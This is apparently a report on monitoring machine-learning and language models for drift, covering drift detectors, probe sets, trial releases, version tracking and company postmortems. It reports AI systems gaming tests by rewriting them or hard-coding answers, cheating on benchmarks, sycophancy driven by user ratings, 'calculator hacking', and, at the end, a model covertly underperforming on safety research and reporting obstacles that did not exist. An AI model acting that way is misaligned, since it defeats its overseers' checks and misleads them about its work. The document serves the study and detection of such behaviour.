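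Every KS test in the study was highly significant, but none detected a change that mattered in operation. On 20 March, for example, the curves for current and training forecasts differed by at most 6.5 points. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below one in ten thousand trillion, yet the curves had nearly the same shape and the forecasts were as accurate as before. Eck and colleagues had hoped to learn whether such alarms come before forecasts get worse, but they couldn't because no model got noticeably worse during the days or weeks they studied.

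Over longer periods, an alarm can get stuck. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and applied it unchanged to loans up to 2018. One of the monitors used the *population stability index*, which sorts cases into bins and adds up, over all bins,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

A common rule of thumb treats an index above 0.2 as drift, and the index for borrowers' characteristics was already 0.51 in 2009. The combined alarm from four monitors was "critical" every year from 2011. Defaults rose from 13% of loans to as much as 27% over the period, so the model may have got worse. But when Solozobov added artificial noise to borrowers' incomes and debts, the alarm for 2013 was "critical" with or without it. Solozobov also reversed the recorded outcome of up to a quarter of the loans, and no monitor's reading changed, because none of them used the outcomes.

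One way to cut false alarms is to ignore inputs that the model hardly uses. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) ranks a model's inputs by importance and runs the KS test only on those that rank above average. This should help when only the unimportant inputs change. It would not help with the web shop, whose model relies on customers' age in both imagined campaigns.

False alarms also take up the time of the people who judge them. Leest and colleagues quote an engineer who said the main difficulty of being on call was "alert fatigue" and the expertise needed to know when to act. The engineer on call often did not help build the model.

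### Buying a few labels

CDSeer, a drift detector that Pham and colleagues developed with the telecoms company Ericsson, needs experts to label only some of the cases. It trains a second model, the inspector, to do the same task as the working model. A conventional detector then tracks how often the two models disagree. To keep the inspector up to date, CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar ones, and experts label one case from each cluster. Software applies these labels to similar cases and retrains the inspector on the result.

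Pham and colleagues tested it on a month of data from Ericsson's routers, during which equipment upgrades twice changed the relation between traffic readings and congestion. They compared it with ECHO, an earlier method that also uses some labels, and with the Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM that needs every label.

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Drifts found | Cases needing a label |
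|---|---|---|---|
| CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |

CDSeer sent the experts 80 label requests in the month, and ECHO sent 22,459. CDSeer did worse on Google data about failing computer jobs, where only 17.6% of its alarms were correct and it found 35.7% of the drifts, although the reference dates there came from another detector and may themselves be wrong. The results show that a few labels can be enough to find a change, but not how soon, because Pham and colleagues do not report how long CDSeer took to raise its alarms.

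### Gradual and sudden ageing

These detectors are harder to design because models don't always get worse in the same way. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how models age when nobody retrains them. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model, ranging from linear regression to a neural network. They repeatedly trained a model on one year of data, tested it after a randomly chosen interval, and divided its error by its error just after training.

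Vela and colleagues found that performance got worse over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model they tested. This is not evidence about incentives, because the models stayed fixed after training. It also does not settle whether learned systems decline gradually, because the paper describes both gradual and rapid decline without counting how often each occurred. In one example, a neural network remained accurate for about a year and then rapidly got worse, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, which a monitor of average error could miss.

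Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the sudden failures show that a learned system can fail abruptly even when its surroundings change slowly.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, who cite the study, tried to turn this observation into a rule for when to retrain. They retrained models of computer failures only when their detector raised an alarm. The models performed about as well as ones retrained on a fixed schedule, and experts had to label about 30,000 fewer cases for failing jobs and 260,000 fewer for failing disks.

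### When the labels share the fault

In the invented hospital, the labels are the nurses' acknowledgements, which improve as the policy drifts. If the share of warnings that nobody acknowledges in time falls from 20% to 17%, DDM raises no alarm, because it reacts only to increases. Iovine and colleagues defend this design by arguing that only a decline in performance calls for action, which is reasonable when the labels are right.

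DDM's baseline would also fall to the lower figure. Suppose the hospital issued 10,000 warnings at each rate and then repaired the policy, returning the share to 20%. The repair would trigger a DDM alarm about 13,700 warnings later.

A KS test on patients' ages and vital signs would find nothing either, because the same kinds of patients keep arriving. A test on the model's outputs might find something, since retraining can change how many warnings the model gives. But monitors commonly compare a model with its own training period, as those at IBM did, and the IBM models were due for retraining every month. With a new baseline each month, a change that builds up over a year would appear only as twelve small steps.

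A standard detector could raise an alarm about Facebook's ranking, because publishers responded to the incentive and so changed the inputs too. Suppose 10% of posts were angry before the new ranking and 12% were some months later. With 10,000 posts from each period, the KS limit is 1.9 percentage points, so the test would detect the shift. But an election campaign could trigger the same alarm. The usual response is to retrain the model on the latest comments and reactions, which would fit it more closely to angry posts and give publishers more reason to write them.

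The hospital's detectors fail because they use the wrong measurements, and DDM would work with better ones. The table uses invented rates to show what DDM would do with four different measures, assuming 1,000 earlier cases of each kind, 100 warnings a day and ten patients a day who deteriorate.

| Measure | Before drift | After drift | DDM's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings not acknowledged in time | 20% | 17% | No alarm |
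| Patients aged over 75 | 26% | 26% | No alarm, apart from chance |
| Deteriorating patients who got no warning | 10% | 15% | Alarm after about 70 days |
| Warnings for patients with staff already at the bedside | 30% | 40% | Alarm after about 5 days |

The bedside measure is much faster because warnings are more common than deteriorations and the change is larger, but it requires the hospital to guess in advance how the model might exploit its reward. Counting deteriorations without a warning requires no such guess, so it would also reveal drift that nobody had imagined, but about 35 additional patients would deteriorate without a warning before the alarm.

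A detector like CDSeer might shorten that wait. Labelling 0.6% of 1,000 decisions a day would require a doctor to judge about six patients. CDSeer picks cases from all the inputs, so these would include patients for whom the model gave no warning. The doctor would have to judge whether each patient needed help without seeing how quickly a nurse responded. If the hospital used acknowledgements as labels instead, the inspector would learn the same fault as the model, and their predictions would continue to match.

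## Fixed probes and trial releases as behavioural canaries

A behavioural canary lets the people who run a system look for a change before it reaches everyone. They choose the test cases themselves, or choose who gets a new version first, whereas a drift detector has to work with whatever cases arrive.

Besides replaying its 500 old patient records, the invented hospital could use the new model on one ward for two weeks before installing it elsewhere. It could also test the model on a task that gives it an opportunity to cheat, such as an imaginary ward where every patient is healthy and some have a nurse at the bedside. Since no patient there needs a warning, a model that warns about the ones with nurses has probably learned to issue warnings to get acknowledgements.

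### Asking the same questions again

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a model's score on a fixed set of questions can change even when the model has not. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore starts by measuring the size of this variation.

In one part of the test, 30 questions check whether a model turns down access, resources or independence that its task does not require. Each question comes in six wordings, and another language model sorts the answers. Every model answers the whole set twice. Across 40 configurations, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a team that ran this set every week would have little reason for alarm if the score fell by 3 points.

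Kaplan then deliberately caused drift in two small models by training them on medical advice in which a varying share of the answers was subtly harmful. This drift came from bad data rather than a flawed reward, but it gave the canary a change of known strength to detect. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. The table shows how many percentage points its score changed compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

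| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Both rows come from the same trained models and the same questions. With reasoning on, the canary showed nothing clear until 90% of the answers were harmful. A team that tested the 75% model this way and later switched off its reasoning would have deployed a badly changed model after a clean test. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

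An average over many kinds of question can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although the scores for self-interest and for accepting human oversight did. Some changes were also too small to detect reliably. With reasoning off, 30 questions could detect a fall of about 8 points, but training on 25% harmful answers caused a fall of about 5.

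### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers 84% of a probe set correctly and its successor would answer 82% correctly. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm if nothing has changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions, which in its simplest form is

items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ fall²

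The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The variance measures how much the difference between the two versions changes from item to item.

If each version answers its own random set of questions, the variances of the two versions add up to 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.282. Detecting a fall of 0.02 therefore takes 7.84 × 0.282 ÷ 0.02², or about 5,500 questions per version.

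Giving both versions the same items lowers this number, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. The team can then compare the versions question by question. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance becomes

variance = share of items whose result changes − fall²

A fall of 2 points could mean that 2% of the results went from right to wrong and none went the other way. It could also mean that 15% went from right to wrong and 13% went from wrong to right, which is about what would happen if the two versions' results were independent.

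| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 5,500 |
| 8% | 6% | 2,750 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,170 |
| 2% | 0% | 385 |

The 2,750 in the table is a reasonable first guess for language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This variance is about 0.13 at 84% and 0.15 at 82%. Pairing therefore roughly halves the number of items needed. Two versions of one model may agree more often than the pairs in that study, which would reduce the number further.

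Averaging several answers to each question also helps, because it reduces the noise from models answering the same question differently. Wang found that this is usually most of the paired noise. Suppose it accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14 variance, and real differences between questions account for the other 0.02. With ten answers to each question, the total variance falls to 0.032, and about 630 questions are enough. But each version then has to produce 6,300 answers instead of 2,750, so repetition reduces the number of questions to write but requires more computing.

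Six wordings of one question provide less information than six different questions, because a model that misunderstands one wording will often misunderstand the others. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the uncertainty of the results was three times as large after accounting for the grouping by passage. Making up for that would take nine times as many items.

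By the same arithmetic, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall of about 4.7 points or more with its 500 records, if its model varied as much as a language model. If it ran the comparison every month, it should expect a false alarm about once every 20 months. However, a computer can run the new model on 5,500 old records as soon as the model is ready, while an auditor who needs 5,500 real decisions has to wait for the hospital to make them.

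### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

A planted task can make the signal much larger. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, for example, a test might require 5. The "one-off" version of each task changes one expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so no program could pass both without cheating.

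Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to edit the tests. Any model that passes has therefore cheated, whatever its motives. The researchers used 349 tasks based on repairs to real software and 103 based on self-contained programming puzzles, each in both versions. From the repair tasks, they removed any altered task that could be passed with the original solution or with no solution at all.

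OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some models rewrote the tests. Others recognised the test's input and returned the expected output, or built an object that counted as equal to any answer.

Newer models still cheat, but at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on the puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). None of the models passed a conflicting puzzle.

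Testing whether such a canary responds to incentives requires training a model on a bad reward and comparing its behaviour before and after. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments where cheating earned reward. The model's cheating rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3% to 38%. By the formula above, fewer than 20 puzzles would usually be enough to detect a rise that large, although the formula is only approximate for such small sets.

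After the same training, cheating rose only slightly on two other canaries: the impossible repairs and a set of short writing tasks whose instructions reveal an exploitable grading method. A team relying on either might have concluded that little had changed. The hospital's imaginary ward has the same weakness. It would detect a model that favours patients with nurses nearby, but might miss one that had found another way to collect acknowledgements.

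The wording of the task also has to stay fixed. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles with the loosest instructions and on 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting repairs, Zhong and colleagues cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9% by letting it stop and ask for a person. An engineer who tidied up the instructions between two runs could therefore change the cheating rate more than the training did.

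Impossible tasks also show only what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used tasks that agents could do honestly or with a shortcut. They gave agents data and asked them to build a model that predicts well on a public test. In one of three kinds of task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Looking it up raises the public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources.

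Seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs on average, with rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. An explicit warning against cheating lowered the average by only about 6 percentage points. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gap between visible and hidden tests for 30 larger programming projects. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. In both benchmarks, the hidden test is an independent measure.

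### The GPT-4o update

In a trial release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, leaves the others on the old version, and compares the two groups. The comparison doesn't need a list of questions, so it could reveal a problem nobody had thought of, but only if the problem affects something the company measures about those users.

OpenAI ran such a trial before it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The company describes what followed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including some to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

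Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Before release, the company ran offline tests on the update, which are fixed probes of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and programming. The results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the experienced staff who spent time talking to it said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The list of things to check by hand did not include sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

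No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned them into release tests. It relied on the good numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
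| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

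The trial could not have given much warning, because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged its trials by thumbs ratings, by which of two answers users preferred, and by how much they used the product. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. If more agreeable answers earn more approval in training, they will also earn more in the trial. This is Goodhart's law again, since the same measure was both the target and the check. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

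The overlap was not complete. People might have tired of flattery and used the chatbot less, and a longer trial could have shown this. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial could also have included an independent measure. For example, graders could have read a sample of conversations from both groups and counted how often the model agreed with a user who was wrong.

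Trial releases can work better when the harm shows up in incidents rather than in ratings. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new model for long tasks after several incidents, then built tests from the failures it observed.

### Caught in days, or overruled beforehand

One can read the GPT-4o story as a success. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and fixed it quickly by restoring the previous version, which it still had. At the Boston hospital, by contrast, the lead-test alert was missing for 850 days.

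But this count starts at release, while the drift began in training, on a date that OpenAI does not give. The testers sensed that something was off before any of the 500 million users could. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the trial more weight than the testers' judgement.

The testers had not named the fault, and their unease was weak evidence of one if they often felt the same about harmless updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but did not say in its account what testers thought of the others.

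Still, a vague doubt from experienced people is a good reason to spend a day or two writing questions that would confirm it or rule it out, and OpenAI could have done this before deciding whether to release the update. Writing them would probably not have been hard, since VentureBeat could already cite a sycophancy test by the developer Tim Duffy when it reported on the rollback. The second reading therefore seems stronger. The early sign was weak, but following it up would have taken little effort, and the clear warning came from people who were already being flattered.

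OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the trial looks good.

### Replaying real conversations

A sycophancy test detects only sycophancy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company has begun to replay real conversations through new models before release to look for problems it has not yet named. Software takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and deletes the old model's last reply. The new model writes its own reply, and other models search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known kinds. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to see how accurate the pre-release count was as a forecast.

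Replayed conversations look less like a test than planted tasks do. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether various records came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 100% for a group of reward-hacking tests that included impossible programming tasks. A model that can tell tests from real use does not necessarily behave differently in them, but its low cheating rate on planted tasks is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

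The method is credited with finding one new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" and regards as a form of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's announcement says that replaying conversations helped to reveal new problems before release, but in the paper Williams and colleagues say that they ran this analysis afterwards and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in time. They add that the behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence of how well the method finds rarer faults. It was also the only important new misbehaviour they knew of in the conversations they studied, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026.

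For familiar kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were useful but uneven. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, did so in seven. The forecasts were typically off from the true rate by a factor of 1.5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A team relying only on the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved.

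OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it at all. Old conversations also come from people who were talking to an old model, so they can't show how people will respond to a new one. At Facebook, publishers changed their posts after the ranking changed, which a replay of earlier data could not have revealed.

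### What a canary can do for written rules

Replaying old cases works better for rules than for language models. A rule-based system should always give the same output for the same input, so a single changed answer proves that something has changed, and 5,500 items aren't needed. If the Boston hospital had run the file of an imaginary two-year-old with no lead test through its alerts every night, it would have noticed the accidental edit the next morning. The number of test cases needed depends on how many rules and conditions they have to cover.

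However, the test cases have to pass through the same steps as real ones. The thyroid alert at that hospital failed for new patients because the code for their drug had changed. A test file saved before the change would have contained the old code, so the alert would still have worked for it. To catch the fault, staff would have had to enter a new order for the drug through the screen doctors use, with a start date more than a year in the past.

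The set doesn't include edge cases that nobody foresaw, so running it more often won't find them. Replaying can even hide a fault. If the hospital tested NEWS with a patient whose breaths nobody had counted, the score would be too low every night, but the software would report no fault because the score matched the stored one. The hospital would add the house-fire patient with carbon monoxide poisoning only after someone had thought of such a patient or the oxygen valve had harmed one. After that, the canary would catch the same fault if it came back.

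Fixed probes detect drift in learned policies more easily than they detect rare gaps in rules. When retraining moves a policy in the wrong direction, it often changes the answers to ordinary cases too, so 500 ordinary records can reveal drift that nobody anticipated. The same records don't reveal a rare gap in a set of rules, because the rules answer ordinary cases correctly both before and after the gap harms someone.

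A trial release has little chance of finding such a gap. If one ward makes 50 of the hospital's 1,000 daily decisions, a two-week trial there covers 700 decisions. It has a 0.07% chance of including an input that occurs once in a million decisions.

Knight Capital's last update shows that a gradual release can miss a fault even when its trigger is common. The staged installation gave engineers several days to notice a problem, but the orders that set off the old function arrived only after it was complete. A planted case would have suited this fault better. One test order with the reused flag, sent to each server while it was disconnected from the exchanges, would probably have exposed the server the technician had missed.

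## Tracking behaviour from one model version to the next

Tracking a model's behaviour across versions can reveal a change too small to look wrong in any single release. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one such change, involving the word "goblin".

### A word that someone asked to count

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked colleagues to check for both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

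A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the creatures became common enough for users to notice them too. A second analysis traced many of them to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without Nerdy.

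The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This was a small case of incentive-driven drift, because the reward was a proxy for playfulness and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to raise it.

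OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward makes creatures more common in the model's outputs, and engineers then reuse some of those outputs for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. This makes the model more likely to mention creatures in any context, so its next batch of outputs contains even more of them.

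A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can grow. Suppose engineers reuse the better-scoring half of a model's outputs as training examples, and that half includes 75% of the outputs that mention creatures. If the model copies its examples faithfully, the share of outputs that mention creatures grows by half each round, from one in 1,000 to about one in 90 after six rounds, even though the scorer's preference does not get stronger. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, but it does not say how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from the reward alone.

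### Four months from the number to the cause

OpenAI first measured the behaviour in November 2025. It retired the Nerdy personality about four months later, in mid-March 2026, and also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added a standing instruction telling the model to stop. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also covers raccoons, pigeons and any other animal not clearly relevant.

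If a company starts training a new version every few months and takes four months to explain a fault, the next version will often have the same fault.

The delay arose because nobody had set up a counter for the word "goblin". Staff counted it only because one researcher had seen it and asked. A counter would have needed little time to detect the change. Suppose the word normally appears in one answer in 10,000. By the first-order formula for CUSUM, a counter tuned to a 175% rise would raise the alarm after about 110,000 answers. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so that would take a few minutes.

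Tracking all 100,000 words instead, with the same overall allowance for false alarms, would only double the delay in detecting a change. But a new version probably changes the frequency of thousands of words for harmless reasons, and someone would have to pick out "goblin" among the changes. OpenAI's later search found that "troll" and "ogre" were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

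The word "goblin" was worth following up mainly because nobody could explain its use, even though it was reasonable to conclude in November that it did no harm. A reward that accidentally favours goblins might also favour other things.

### The same name in March and June

Tracking changes is harder for people outside a company, because the company can change a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known early attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same three months.

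Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, replied that the test had measured a change of habit, not a loss of ability. A model that cannot recognise primes might usually answer "prime" in one version and "composite" in the next. Its score then depends on the mix of numbers in the test, and always giving the same answer would score 50% on an even mix. The comparison still showed that the service had changed, which matters to anyone whose software relied on the old habit, but it took a different kind of test to explain the fall in the score.

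*ChatLog* (2023) repeated its tests on ChatGPT over several months and found that the results changed in steps. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. Performance then stayed stable until it shifted again between June and July, probably because OpenAI had released new versions. So even if a policy drifts gradually during training, its users may see a sudden change on the day of an update.

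Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Detecting a change from one letter

Newer tests that cost very little to run can detect that a model has changed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Some companies' interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these logarithms to compare a model with an earlier version of it.

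Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It does this ten times, and ten times again at a later date. For each token that appears in the results, it averages the log-probabilities from each date, and then calculates

S = average over all tokens of |earlier average − later average|

If one token's average moved from −1.20 to −1.26 and another's from −2.10 to −2.02, S would be 0.07. That number means little by itself, because the values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Servers process requests in changing batches and on different chips, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The test therefore shuffles the twenty results into two random groups of ten, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If only three shuffles in 1,000 give a value at least as large as the original, chance is a poor explanation.

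Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models and compared their method with two older ones. In the table, the score is the chance that a test rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. The costs are for hourly testing at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What it asks for | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token after the letter "x" | 91.5% | $0.14 |
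| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Longer answers to 25 prompts | 67.0% | $146 |

The cheapest test was also the most sensitive. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The algebra questions detected a change only when about a sixteenth of the weights were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting a popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

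Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 live interfaces every hour for more than four months. Each model changed an average of 2.2 times a year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 times a year at another, Chutes.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) found that only 23% of the interfaces reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. Its method instead looks for inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. If an update raised the log-probability of one answer by 0.02 relative to the other, the model would choose that answer 50.5% of the time instead of 50% under ordinary random sampling, which is very hard to detect. But many interfaces let users lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0.01, the model would choose that answer 88% of the time.

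A dishonest provider might recognise such odd requests and send them to the right model while serving everyone else a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like normal traffic. The auditor generates many answers to each prompt with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the provider's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks indicates a substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating those answers by calculating how likely the provider's answers are under the model the provider claims to serve.

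None of these tests shows whether a change is for the worse. A new chip in a data centre could trigger an alarm as easily as a change in the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests such as Kaplan's do show what has changed, but they are much less sensitive and can miss shifts of several percentage points. An outside auditor could run the one-letter test every hour and pay for the behavioural questions only after an alarm. A company that already knows when it retrains its model would learn nothing from the one-letter test.

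### Worse answers from an unchanged model

Users can also be right that a model's answers have got worse even though nobody has retrained it. Anthropic has published two accounts of this, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which covers the spring of 2026.

| Cause | Start | Discovery | Fix or reversal | Days from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
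| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August at the earliest | From 4 September | 30 |
| Faulty server setting | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 |
| Hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 and 12 September | 9–18 |
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | 7 April | 34 |
| Software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | 15 |
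| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 4 |

The first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour on 31 August it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped as soon as the traffic change was made, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people encountered the fault repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

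Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, a drop that would take about 17,000 questions to detect reliably at the noise levels typical of language models. The one-letter test would probably have missed it too, since ten independent requests would have had only about an 8% chance of reaching a wrong server.

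On 12 September, more than a week after the first rollback, staff added another affected model, Opus 3, to the log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

The 2026 problems affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort to make the tool faster, and announced the change to users. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results, but it misjudged how much people would mind. Anthropic found nothing wrong with the instruction about length in weeks of internal testing, and saw a 3% drop only when staff ran a broader set of evaluations after complaints.

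To a user, this would have looked much like incentive-driven drift. Comparing results by version name would not have helped in August 2025, because Sonnet 4 was the same model before and after the fault began. Replaying old questions on an isolated copy would have suggested that the fault was in the systems around the model. The repairs were also easier than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could reverse a setting within days of finding it, whereas OpenAI had already started training a model on data that contained the goblins.

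### Better on one test and worse on another

In the second half of 2026, several comparisons of successive versions gave mixed results. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) dates the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to July and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, to 3 September. By then OpenAI's researchers had already noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist when they used it for safety research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the first observation to 20 August. It is a Chinese account of the findings OpenAI published on 4 November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. One project made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

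OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol completed essentially the same share in both.

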